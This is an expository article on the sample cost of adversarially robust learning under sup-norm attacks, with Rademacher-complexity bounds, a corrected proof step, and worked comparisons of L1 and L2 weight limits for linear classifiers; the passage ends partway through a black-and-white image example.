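# Sparse weights and the data needed to learn classifiers that resist sup-norm attacks

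## What is sup-norm robust learning, and how is its data cost measured?

Sup-norm robust learning means training a classifier that still gives the right label after someone has changed every coordinate of its input by a small amount, in whichever direction does the most harm. Interest in the subject grew quickly around 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary photographs could fail on altered copies that looked the same to a person. They called these copies adversarial examples. Most work since then has been on attacks and defences, but a smaller body of theory covers how much data robust learning needs. A classifier that resists attack can need far more training examples than one that does not, and in some settings the number of extra examples grows with the number of input coordinates. Sparse classifiers, which put their weight on a few coordinates,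 are one candidate remedy, though whether they help depends a good deal on how one defines helping.

### The attack and the two kinds of error

An input is a vector x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 when there are two classes. A sup-norm (L∞) attack of size ε replaces x with some x′ in which each coordinate lies within ε of its original value. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018), the attacker sees the trained classifier and then picks the allowed x′ with the highest loss.

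Suppose a picture has four grey pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "striped" if the total is positive. Here the total is 0.4. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.11 darkens the bright pixels and lightens the dark ones, which gives 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51. The total is now −0.04, so the answer flips. Each pixel changed only slightly, but all four changes lowered the total. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates (32 × 32 pixels, three colour values each), so an attacker can combine 3,072 small changes, each usually limited to ε = 8/255 of the brightness range.

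*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares two error rates. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a random example (x, y). The robust error is the probability that an attacker can change x to some allowed x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y. The robust error is always at least as large as the standard error, because the attacker may also leave x unchanged.

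The usual defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimizing the average loss on the n training examples, the learner minimizes the average worst-case loss:

minimize over f: (1/n) Σᵢ max { loss(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) : every coordinate of xᵢ′ within ε of xᵢ }

The inner maximum has an exact formula for linear classifiers but is approximated for neural networks, typically by projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips any coordinate that has moved by more than ε. A network's measured robust accuracy is therefore its accuracy against the strongest attack tried, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

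The robust generalization gap is the robust error on new data minus the robust error on the training data. It can be large. Yin and colleagues cited as motivation a residual network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, that reached about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images but 47% on test images. Schmidt and colleagues reported the same 47%, along with about 87% accuracy on unchanged test images, so most of the errors occurred only under attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found about 90% robust test accuracy and a small gap.

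The 47% was the best published result of its day, but it has since been surpassed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 98 CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard. The best has 75.28% robust accuracy, and the mean is 53.44%. Data seems to have contributed much of the progress. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% with a model trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself supplies 50,000. They also predict a ceiling near 90%, about human accuracy, because some attacked images no longer look like their label. There is still a gap between robust training and test accuracy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracks training runs in which robust test accuracy peaks and then declines while robust training accuracy keeps rising.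 The effect is mild at ε = 2/255 and much worse at 8/255.

### Norms and their duals

A norm is a measure of the length of a vector. The L1 norm ‖w‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, the L2 norm ‖w‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute value. A sup-norm attack is thus any change v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε. The three norms can disagree wildly about the same vector. Compare a flat vector, whose d coordinates all equal 1/√d, with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere:

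| Vector | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, general d | √d | 1 | 1/√d |
| Flat, d = 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One coordinate, any d | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both vectors have Euclidean length 1, but at d = 10,000 the flat one's L1 norm is 100 times as large as the other's, and the ratio grows with d.

Duality connects these lengths to attacks. The dual of a norm maps w to the largest inner product ⟨w, v⟩ over all v whose length in the original norm is at most one. If that norm is L∞, each coordinate of v can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The inner product is largest when each coordinate of v is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the corresponding coordinate of w. It then equals the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, which is ‖w‖₁, so L1 is the dual of L∞. L∞ is also the dual of L1, because when the absolute values of v's coordinates can sum to at most one, the inner product is largest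 if v is nonzero only where w has its largest coordinate in absolute value, which gives ‖w‖∞. The L2 norm is its own dual.

A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so its signed score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right. The most a sup-norm attacker can lower this score is ε‖w‖₁. (In the four-pixel picture ‖w‖₁ = 4, and 0.4 − 0.11 × 4 = −0.04.) *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) applies the same reasoning to attacks measured in an arbitrary norm, where the maximum drop is ε times the dual norm of the weights. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.03, a sup-norm attacker can lower the score of the flat vector by 3 and that of the one-coordinate vector by 0.03. The one-coordinate vector isn't necessarily the better classifier, though, because the flat vector may start from a much higher score if all 10,000 coordinates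 carry some signal.

### Rademacher complexity and the basic bound

A learner sees training error and cares about error on new data. How far apart can they be? One standard answer looks at how easily the class of candidate classifiers could fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training examples and write down σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then search the class H for the function whose values on the examples line up best with those random signs. The average of that best match, over all the coin tosses, is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

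Rad(H) = (1/n) · E[ sup over h in H of Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ) ]

Here zᵢ is the i-th example. A class with one function scores 0, because a fixed function's agreement with random signs averages to zero. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample scores 1, the highest possible score for functions with those values. If a class can fit random signs, a good fit to the real labels is only weak evidence that the learned function will do well on new examples.

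Linear functions show where the dependence on n comes from. Let H contain all w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, and let every input have Euclidean length at most B. For given signs, the best w points along the vector Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, and the match is W times the length of that vector. The squared length averages to Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₂² because the cross terms cancel over the random signs. The average length is therefore at most B√n, and dividing by n gives a complexity of at most WB/√n. This bound depends on the number of coordinates d only through B, which can grow when the inputs have more coordinates.

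Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds from this quantity. For a loss between 0 and 1, the form that matters here is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 · Rad(L) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

R(f) is the population risk, the expected loss on new data. Rₙ(f) is the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample. L is the class of loss functions that the classifiers give rise to. The last term is there so that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It is small (about 0.04 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05) and does not depend on the dimension.

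The robust version of the theorem replaces the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss. This loss also lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies unchanged, as Yin and colleagues point out. The difficulty is in bounding the middle term, which is now the adversarial Rademacher complexity. If the loss equals 1 on every mistake, then R(f) is at least the robust error, so the inequality bounds the robust error too. A common choice is the ramp loss, which is 1 for signed scores of zero or below and falls linearly to 0 at a chosen score γ. With that loss, Rad(L) is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the attacked scores.

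Suppose the complexity of the loss class is C/√n, and the learner wants the middle term 2C/√n to be at most t. Solving for n gives n ≥ 4C²/t². For t = 0.05, that is 1,600 examples when C = 1 and 160,000 when C = 10. Because C is squared, an attack that multiplies C by √d multiplies the number of examples in the guarantee by d. This kind of dependence on dimension arises for linear classifiers with an L2 limit on the weights, and Yin and colleagues showed that an L1 limit removes it.

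### Bound, gap and sample cost

This alone does not show that L1 limits on the weights reduce the amount of data needed, because "better robust generalization" can mean a smaller upper bound, a smaller generalization gap, or fewer samples for a given robust error. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, nor does a smaller gap guarantee that fewer samples are enough.

An upper bound is a guarantee that covers every classifier in the class at once. Yin and colleagues note that Rademacher complexity also bounds the largest generalization gap in the class from below, up to constants, so a large complexity means that some classifier in the class generalizes badly, though not necessarily the one that training picks. Lowering the bound may therefore strengthen the guarantee without changing how the trained classifier behaves.

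The gap is more solid in that it is measured, but it can shrink without lowering the robust error on new data. A classifier that gives every input the same label is immune to attack. Its robust error is about the same on training and new data, so its gap is close to zero, but with two equally common classes it is wrong half the time. A heavy penalty on the weights can also raise the robust training error by more than it narrows the gap. The early evidence for L1 limits is hard to interpret for this reason. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images with an L1 penalty and found that the gap fell as the penalty rose. They reported the gap without the robust test error, so we can't tell whether the penalized classifiers were any more robust on new images.

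The sample cost of robustness is the number of training examples needed to reach a given robust error, compared with the number needed for the same standard error. The question for enforced sparsity is whether it lowers that number. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) also argues for counting samples and comes close to measuring the cost on real images. With total computation held fixed, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training subset added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy (the share of test images on which the right label is provably safe from attack). The attacks were Euclidean, so the figure doesn't transfer to the sup-norm, but robust accuracy clearly depended on the amount of data.

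Prach and Lampert also construct a case in which the number of examples needed is exponential in d. All but one of the coordinates are random signs, and the label is an unknown, arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate also gives the label, but at a tiny magnitude. A classifier that uses only that coordinate is always right on unchanged inputs, but an attacker can defeat it with a tiny change. A robust classifier exists, but finding it requires learning the arbitrary function almost entry by entry. With 27 coordinates and a million examples, no learning algorithm reaches 51% robust accuracy on average. The fragile classifier is as sparse as possible, so sparsity alone does not make a classifier robust.

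Recent theory can seem to show the opposite. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that, for any class and any set of allowed changes, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way) is enough, whatever the data distribution. This matches the number needed without an attacker, up to a constant factor. The method runs an idealized, exact form of adversarial training on many random subsets of the data and combines the results by vote, so the final classifier may lie outside the original class. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had obtained the same rate slightly earlier for the case in which some classifier in the class has zero robust error.

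Yet Schmidt and colleagues describe a simple Gaussian problem in which one example is enough for low standard error, but low robust error takes a number that grows roughly as √d. Both results can hold because a distribution-free guarantee has to cover the hardest distribution. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, that distribution requires on the order of d examples even without an attacker, so an extra √d adds relatively little. On an easy distribution, where ordinary learning needs very few examples, the same √d is almost the entire requirement. Any claim that sparsity reduces the data needed must therefore specify the distributions it covers.

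## Why does limiting the L1 norm of the weights remove the dimension penalty?

A sup-norm attack can change a linear classifier's output by an amount proportional to the L1 norm of the weights, so limiting that norm directly limits the damage. Limiting the L2 norm protects much less, because weights in d dimensions with an L2 norm of W can have an L1 norm as large as W√d. This factor of √d is the dimension penalty. Yin and colleagues used this observation to prove a theorem with upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor. One step of the printed proof is wrong, but the theorem holds.

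### The worst attack costs ε‖w‖₁

The L1 norm is the dual of the sup-norm, so an attacker can lower the signed score y⟨w, x⟩ by at most ε‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches that limit by adding −ε·y·sign(wⱼ) to each coordinate xⱼ, which takes ε|wⱼ| off the score each time. The lowest score under attack is therefore

min over allowed x′ of y⟨w, x′⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

With weights (3, −1, 0.5), label +1 and ε = 0.1, the worst change to the input is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). It lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, 0.1 × 4.5. A coordinate with zero weight does not affect the score, however much the attacker changes it.

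The worst change to an example x depends on the weights and the label but not on x itself. An attacker can therefore compute one pattern, add it to every positive example and subtract it from every negative one, and no other attack on this classifier does better. This lowers every example's margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. The attack adds only this one number per classifier to the ordinary case, and the extra complexity comes from how widely that number varies across the class.

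The identity also makes the worst-case loss easy to compute. If a loss never increases as the score increases, it is largest where the score is lowest, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁.

### What the attack adds to the complexity

Yin and colleagues consider all linear classifiers whose weight vector w satisfies ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |wⱼ|^p)^(1/p) is the Lp norm and p is at least 1. The L∞ norm is the limit as p grows. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the L2 norm is its own dual and the dual of the L1 norm is the L∞ norm.

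The adversarial Rademacher complexity of this class is the average, over random signs σᵢ, of the best match between the signs and the scores after attack:

(1/n) · E[ sup over ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W of Σᵢ σᵢ ( yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ ) ]

Two abbreviations tidy this up. Let u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ, the signed sum of the inputs, and let v = ε·Σᵢ σᵢ, which is ε times the surplus of plus signs over minus signs. The quantity inside the expectation becomes

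sup over ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W of ⟨w, u⟩ − v‖w‖₁

The attack adds a term to ⟨w, u⟩ that depends on the coin tosses only through v. In n fair tosses, one sign typically outnumbers the other by about √n. If minus signs are in the majority, v is negative, and a classifier with a large L1 norm matches the signs better than it would without the attack. If plus signs are in the majority, a large L1 norm hurts the match, but the class also contains vectors with small norms, so the loss is limited. On average, the attack improves the best match in the class by roughly ε√n times the largest L1 norm. Dividing by n gives ε/√n times the largest L1 norm, up to a constant.

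If ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W·d^(1/q), which it reaches when all the coordinates of w are equal and ‖w‖ₚ = W. This maximum is W√d for p = 2 but only W for p = 1, because there the limit applies to the L1 norm itself.

This is the content of Yin and colleagues' Theorem 2. Write Rad for the complexity of the class without an attack and Rad′ for its adversarial complexity. Then for some constant c between 0 and 1, the same for every sample, dimension and p,

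max{ Rad, c·εW·d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad′ ≤ Rad + εW·d^(1/q)/√n

The left side implies that an attack never reduces the complexity, and that for every p above 1 the complexity contains a power of d that no proof can remove.

The table shows how many examples are needed to shrink the extra term εW·d^(1/q)/√n when W = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit.

| Limit on the weights | q | d^(1/q) | n at which the extra term is 0.01 |
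|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ∞ | 1 | 100 |
| Lp with p = 1.1 | 11 | 1.83 | about 340 |
| Lp with p = 1.5 | 3 | 9.22 | about 8,500 |
| L2 | 2 | 28 | 78,400 |
| L∞ | 1 | 784 | about 61 million |

The L2 figure is d = 784 times the L1 figure. The row for p = 1.1 shows that the "unavoidable" power of d can still be small. It is less than a factor of two at this dimension, and only about 3 even for photographs with 150,528 coordinates (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). The sharp divide between p = 1 and other values of p appears only as d grows without bound. For a fixed d, the penalty grows gradually as p moves away from 1.

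### A missing positive part in the proof

The supremum above has an exact solution. For any given magnitudes |wⱼ|, the best sign for wⱼ is the sign of uⱼ, which turns the expression into Σⱼ |wⱼ|·(|uⱼ| − v). Where |uⱼ| is smaller than v, any weight at all lowers the sum, so the best w is zero there. Duality takes care of the remaining coordinates, and the supremum is

W · ‖(|u| − v)₊‖_q

Here |u| takes absolute values coordinate by coordinate, and (t)₊ equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise.

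Yin and colleagues write W·‖u − v·sign(u)‖_q instead. Each coordinate of that vector has absolute value | |uⱼ| − v |, so a coordinate that should contribute zero contributes v − |uⱼ|. The error comes from replacing sign(w) with sign(u), which is valid only for vectors w whose signs agree with those of u, and then taking the supremum over all w again.

One training example with one coordinate shows the difference. Let x = 0.05, y = 1, ε = 0.1 and W = 1. If the coin gives +1, the quantity to maximize is 0.05w − 0.1|w|, which has a maximum of 0 at w = 0, but the printed formula gives 0.05. If the coin gives −1, the true maximum and the printed formula are both 0.15. Averaging the two outcomes gives a true complexity of 0.075, while the printed formula gives 0.1.

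An overestimate could easily invalidate a lower bound, though not an upper bound, so the second half of the proof needs redoing. Both bounds still hold, with new constants.

For the upper bound, (|uⱼ| − v)₊ is at most |uⱼ| + (−v)₊. The first part leads back to the ordinary complexity, because a random sign times a fixed label is still a random sign. The second part is the same in all d coordinates, so its Lq norm is (−v)₊·d^(1/q). By symmetry the average of (−v)₊ is half the average of |v|, and the average of |v| is at most ε√n. This gives

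Rad′ ≤ Rad + ½ · εW·d^(1/q)/√n

which is better than the printed bound by a factor of two in the extra term.

The lower bound has two parts. The first, that Rad′ is at least Rad, follows from pairing each sequence of tosses with its opposite. Flipping all the signs changes v to −v and leaves |u| unchanged. In each coordinate, (|uⱼ| − v)₊ + (|uⱼ| + v)₊ is at least 2|uⱼ|, so by the triangle inequality the two norms add up to at least 2‖u‖_q. The second part, which depends on the dimension, comes from keeping only the sequences with v < 0. Each coordinate of (|u| − v)₊ is then at least |v|, so the norm is at least |v|·d^(1/q). These sequences contribute half the average of |v|, and that average is at least ε√(n/2) by Khintchine's inequality, a standard estimate for sums of random signs. The extra term in the lower bound is therefore at least εW·d^(1/q)/(2√2·√n).

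The theorem is therefore correct as Yin and colleagues state it. Their upper constant of 1 is larger than necessary, and they don't specify c, but c = 1/(2√2), about 0.35, works. With the sharper upper constant, the counts in the table fall to a quarter (19,600 under the L2 limit and 25 under the L1 limit), and the ratio between them is unchanged. The lower bound implies that under the L2 limit, with the same d, ε and W, the complexity can't drop below 0.01 until n reaches about 9,800, whatever the images look like.

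### Attacks measured in other norms

Is there something special about L1, or does it only matter because the attack is in the sup-norm? Awasthi and colleagues answered this by letting the attacker make any change whose Lr norm is at most ε, for any r from 1 to ∞. The cost of the worst attack is again ε times the dual norm of the weights, here ‖w‖_{r*} with 1/r + 1/r* = 1. Their theorem has the same shape as the one above:

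Rad′ ≤ Rad + ½ · (εW/√n) · max( d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1 )

The matching lower bound is again the larger of Rad and the extra term, but with 1/(2√2) in place of ½. For r = ∞ and p ≥ 1, the factor is d^(1 − 1/p) = d^(1/q), so the result includes Yin and colleagues' theorem as a special case, with the corrected constants. The proof also avoids the faulty step, because Awasthi and colleagues don't solve for the best w. They write the complexity in several equivalent forms by flipping the signs of the tosses and of w, then average the forms so that either ⟨w, u⟩ or the norm term cancels.

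The factor for the common combinations is as follows, with its value at d = 784 in parentheses where it isn't 1.

| Attack norm | L1 limit on weights | L2 limit | L∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | √d (28) |
| L∞ | 1 | √d (28) | d (784) |

The exponent p of the weight limit should not exceed r*, the dual exponent of the attack norm. An ordinary L2 limit satisfies this rule against Euclidean attacks, and any limit satisfies it against L1 attacks, but only p = 1 satisfies it against sup-norm attacks. The case for L1 limits therefore depends on the sup-norm being the right description of the attacker. Against changes of small Euclidean length, an L1 limit has no advantage over an L2 limit in this part of the bound.

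Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reached a similar upper bound independently and at about the same time as Yin and colleagues. They put separate limits on two norms of the weights, ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂ and, for sup-norm attacks, ‖w‖₁ ≤ M₁. If the inputs have Euclidean length at most B, then

Rad′ ≤ M₂B/√n + εM₁/(2√n)

The dimension does not appear in this formula, but a learner who limits only the L2 norm has to allow for M₁ as large as M₂√d, which brings back the penalty. Khim and Loh proved no lower bound, but they had the correct factor of ½ from the start because they noticed that the zero vector is the best choice whenever the surplus of signs is unfavourable.

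Yin and colleagues and Khim and Loh drew rather different conclusions from almost the same inequality. Yin and colleagues called the dependence on dimension unavoidable without an L1 limit, while Khim and Loh concluded that attacks have only a limited effect on generalization, since they add another term of order 1/√n to a bound that already had one. The conclusions differ because each team holds a different quantity constant as d grows. The added term does not grow with d if M₁ is constant, but it grows as √d if M₂ is constant. Khim and Loh's two-norm form is probably clearer, because it shows which norm controls which part of the bound.

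For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), the average worst-case loss on the training sample is at most the average ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁ times the fraction of examples whose score under attack is below 1. The added term is zero if every example keeps a score of at least 1 under attack. A large L1 norm therefore raises the worst-case training loss only when some ordinary scores are too low to stay at or above 1 under attack.

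### What "dimension-free" leaves out

The theorem bounds what the attack adds. The ordinary complexity Rad is still there, and under an L1 limit it isn't quite free of d. For p = 1 it equals (W/n) times the average of ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖∞, the largest of d signed sums in absolute value. A single such sum has typical size √n when the inputs have coordinates between −1 and 1. The largest of many sums is a little bigger, and by a standard bound on the maximum of random sums, which Awasthi and colleagues reproduce,

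Rad ≤ W · √( 2·ln(2d) / n )

Whether the logarithm is real depends on the data. If every coordinate is a copy of the first, there is in effect only one sum and the logarithm disappears. If the coordinates are independent random signs, the largest sum really does grow this way. (For a fixed p above 1, *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) supplies lower bounds on Rad that match the upper bounds up to a constant factor.)

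A logarithm is a mild kind of growth. Going from 784 coordinates to 150,528 raises √(2·ln(2d)) from 3.8 to 5.0, whereas √d rises from 28 to 388. But in absolute terms the ordinary part dwarfs the part that comes from the attack. Take pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose each image has 100 white pixels and is otherwise black, so that its Euclidean length is 10. With W = 1, ε = 0.1, d = 784 and Yin and colleagues' constants, the two parts are:

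| Limit | Bound on the ordinary part | Extra part from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 10/√n | 2.8/√n |
| L1 | 3.8/√n | 0.1/√n |

At n = 100, the extra part under the L1 limit is 0.01, but the bound on the ordinary part is 0.38. Reducing that bound to 0.01 would take about 147,000 examples. So 100 examples are enough to make the attack's contribution small, but this is not an estimate of how many images a robust classifier needs.

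These numbers are also in units of the score, and the error bound divides them by the ramp loss's γ. With γ = 0.1, a complexity of 0.01 adds at most 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2 to the bound on the robust error.

In the L2 row, the dimension penalty matters when the attack is long compared with the inputs. The extra part is at most εW√d/√n and the usual bound on the ordinary part is WB/√n, so their ratio is ε√d/B, where ε√d is the Euclidean length of the largest allowed change and B is the length of the inputs. In the example, the attack has length 2.8 and the image has length 10, so the penalty adds 28% to the bound. The penalty is larger than the ordinary part only if the attack vector is longer than the inputs, which can happen when the inputs have many coordinates and most of them are close to zero. If every coordinate has a typical size well above ε, the ordinary L2 bound already grows as √d,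 and the attack adds a modest fraction to it.

Comparing rows at W = 1 is somewhat unfair, because the same W defines different classes under different norms. Every vector with L1 norm at most 1 also has L2 norm at most 1, but the reverse is false. For example, the flat vector with 784 coordinates of 1/28 has L2 norm 1 but L1 norm 28, so an L1 limit of 1 excludes it. Raising the limit to 28 would include it, but the extra term would then be 0.1 × 28/√n = 2.8/√n, the same as under the L2 limit. The L1 limit therefore reduces the extra term only if a classifier with a small L1 norm fits the data well, and the gain disappears when the problem requires dense weights.

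The dimension penalty is specific to bounds based on norms. For linear classifiers, a bound based on the VC dimension is of order √(d/n) with or without an attacker, because, as Yin and colleagues mention, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that this dimension does not increase under attack. In ordinary learning, norm limits can give useful guarantees even when there are more coordinates than examples. An L1 limit keeps this advantage under a sup-norm attack, while an L2 limit loses much of it.

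### More than two classes, and the MNIST experiments

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. To make class y′ overtake the correct class y, the attacker can close the distance between their scores by ε‖w_{y′} − w_y‖₁. Yin and colleagues prove that if each weight vector satisfies ‖w_k‖ₚ ≤ W, the attack adds

(2WK/γ) · ε√K·d^(1/q)/√n

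to the bound on the robust error. The dimension again disappears for p = 1, but a factor of K√K remains, about 32 for ten digits. This is only an upper bound, with no lower bound to show that the growth in d or K is real. Khim and Loh have a version that grows as K instead of K√K. In exchange they let the attacker lower the correct score and raise each rival score with separate changes, which overstates the damage to the training examples.

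Yin and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation on MNIST with ten-class linear classifiers. They kept the training set small to make the generalization gap easy to see, and used the exact worst-case attack at every step, which is possible for linear classifiers. In the first experiment, they varied ε and the L1 penalty's weight λ, running each combination ten times with a fresh random sample of 1,000 images each time. As noted earlier, the gap shrank as the penalty grew, though they didn't report the robust test error.

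That agrees with the theory but only weakly supports it, because almost any penalty, if heavy enough, narrows the gap by pushing the weights towards zero. Yin and colleagues didn't test an L2 penalty, which was the natural control for a claim about L1 in particular.

In the second experiment, Yin and colleagues set λ to zero and varied the dimension. From the original 784-pixel images, they made a smaller set with 196 pixels by merging each 2 × 2 patch with values a, b, c and d into one pixel of value √(a² + b² + c² + d²). They made a larger set with 3,136 pixels by replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image, so the usual L2 bound on the ordinary complexity is the same for all three sets, while the square root of the dimension doubles at each step, from 14 to 28 to 56. The measured gap rose with the dimension, which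 is consistent with the theorem.

Training on the enlarged 3,136-pixel images with attack size ε is equivalent to training on the original 784-pixel images with attack size 2ε. Suppose a classifier puts weight w on a pixel of value a. The enlarged image has four copies of that pixel, each with value a/2, so a weight of w/2 on each copy contributes the same amount to the score, 4 × (a/2) × (w/2) = aw. But the absolute weights now add up to 2|w|, so an attack of the same size can change the score by twice as much. Uneven weights on the four copies can't improve on this, because averaging the weights doesn't change the ordinary scores and never raises the average worst-case loss.

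This fits the theorem, whose extra term under an L2 limit depends on ε and d only through ε√d. It also means the experiment can't separate the effect of more coordinates from that of a stronger attack relative to pixel brightness. If Yin and colleagues had copied each pixel at full brightness, the dimension would still have quadrupled, but weights of w/4 on the copies would have given the same scores, and the attack could have shifted those scores by only as much as before. The robust problem would therefore have been exactly as hard.

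## When is the L1 limit worth imposing?

The flat vector in the previous section needed a larger radius W under an L1 limit than under an L2 limit, which cancelled the L1 limit's advantage. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, object to reading the theorem as advice for this reason. When each limit is given the radius the problem requires, the L1 limit works better on some problems and much worse on others.

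### The radius depends on the norm

A classifier with s equal nonzero weights and an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of √s. The smallest L2 limit that allows it is W = 1, which makes the attack's part of the complexity ½ε√d/√n. The smallest L1 limit that allows it is W = √s, which makes that part ½ε√s/√n. Bringing this term down to a given size therefore takes d/s times fewer examples with the L1 limit. With s = 10 and d = 784, the term is 8.9 times smaller and 78 times fewer examples are enough. If all d weights are nonzero, s = d and the L1 limit has no advantage. This reduction applies only to the attack's part of the bound.

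The L1 limit never does worse on the attack's part of the bound. That part is proportional to the largest L1 norm in the class, which is at least ‖w‖₁ for any class containing w and equals ‖w‖₁ for the smallest such L1 class. If an L2 limit is ever the better choice, its advantage must come from the ordinary part of the bound, which is present even without an attacker.

### A bound for data with a robust linear rule

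Tsilivis and colleagues compare the two limits on data that some linear rule w\* labels correctly even under attack. The learner picks the weight vector with the smallest norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1 after the attack. Since w\* also satisfies this condition, the learned vector's norm is at most that of w\*. The ramp loss with γ = 1 is then zero on the training data, and only the complexity is left in the bound. With high probability the robust error is at most

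(2/√n) · ( ‖x‖∞·‖w\*‖₁·√(2·ln(2d)) + ε‖w\*‖₁ ) for the smallest L1 norm

(2/√n) · ( ‖x‖₂·‖w\*‖₂ + ε√d·‖w\*‖₂ ) for the smallest L2 norm

plus the usual term 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Here ‖x‖∞ and ‖x‖₂ are the largest such norms in the training sample.

Two details of the printed statement need correcting. The main text has a factor of 1/(2√n), but the proof in the appendix gives 2/√n. The main text also requires only that w\* give the right sign under attack, which is too weak because w\*/10 gives the same signs and would make the bound ten times smaller. The proof requires w\* to have a score of at least 1 on every attacked example, which restricts how large ε can be.

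Tsilivis and colleagues then assume that all nonzero entries are of order one, and that w\* and the inputs are each either dense or k-sparse. The bounds grow as follows, with the common factor 1/√n omitted.

| Rule w\* | Inputs | L1 limit | L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(ln d) + εd | d + εd |
| k-sparse | Dense | k√(ln d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(ln d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
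| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(ln d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When both are dense, the L2 bound is smaller by a logarithmic factor, and Tsilivis and colleagues expect the two limits to perform about equally as ε grows. But at an ordinary size such as d = 784, the factor √(2·ln(2d)) is 3.8, so the L1 guarantee requires about 15 times as many examples when there is no attack. The bound may overstate this disadvantage, since training methods that favour a small L1 norm did better in their simulations than it suggests.

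When the rule is sparse and the inputs are dense, the L1 limit saves a lot of data even without an attacker (ε = 0), provided k is small. This is the familiar advantage of L1 penalties when only a few inputs matter, and the attack adds little to it. If w\* stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the number of examples in the guarantee by 1.21 under the L2 limit and by 1.05 under the L1 limit (again for d = 784).

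The attack matters most when the rule and the inputs are both sparse. The two bounds are then close at ε = 0. The attack adds only εk to the bound under the L1 limit, but under the L2 limit it adds ε√(kd), which grows with the dimension.

The L2 limit is better when the rule is dense and the inputs are sparse. A k-sparse input can give w\* a score of about k at most, while the attacker can remove about εd, so a dense rule can resist the attack only if ε is below roughly k/d. For any such ε, the attack's term εd is at most k, which is smaller than the √(kd) term in the L2 bound. The L1 bound is at least d√(ln d), so it is larger than the L2 bound by a factor of around √(d/k) or more.

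### Two rules for black-and-white images

Suppose each image has 784 pixels, of which exactly 100 are white (value 1) and the rest black (value 0). In the first problem, the white pixels of a positive image lie at random places in the left half, and those of a negative image in the right half. The natural rule gives weight +c to every pixel on the left and −c to every pixel on the right. A positive image then scores 100c without an attack and, at worst, 100c − 784εc with one, so the rule withstands every attack only if ε is below 100/784, about 0.128.

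At ε = 0.1 the attacked score is 21.6c, so c must be at least 1/21.6 for the score to reach 1. With c = 1/21.6, the rule has an L1 norm of 36.3 and an L2 norm of 1.30. The bracketed expression in the bound is then 36.3 × (3.84 + 0.1) ≈ 143 under the L1 limit and 1.30 × (10 + 2.8) ≈ 16.6 under the L2 limit. Reducing the whole first term to 0.1 takes about 8.2 million examples under the L1 limit and about 110,000 under the L2 limit.

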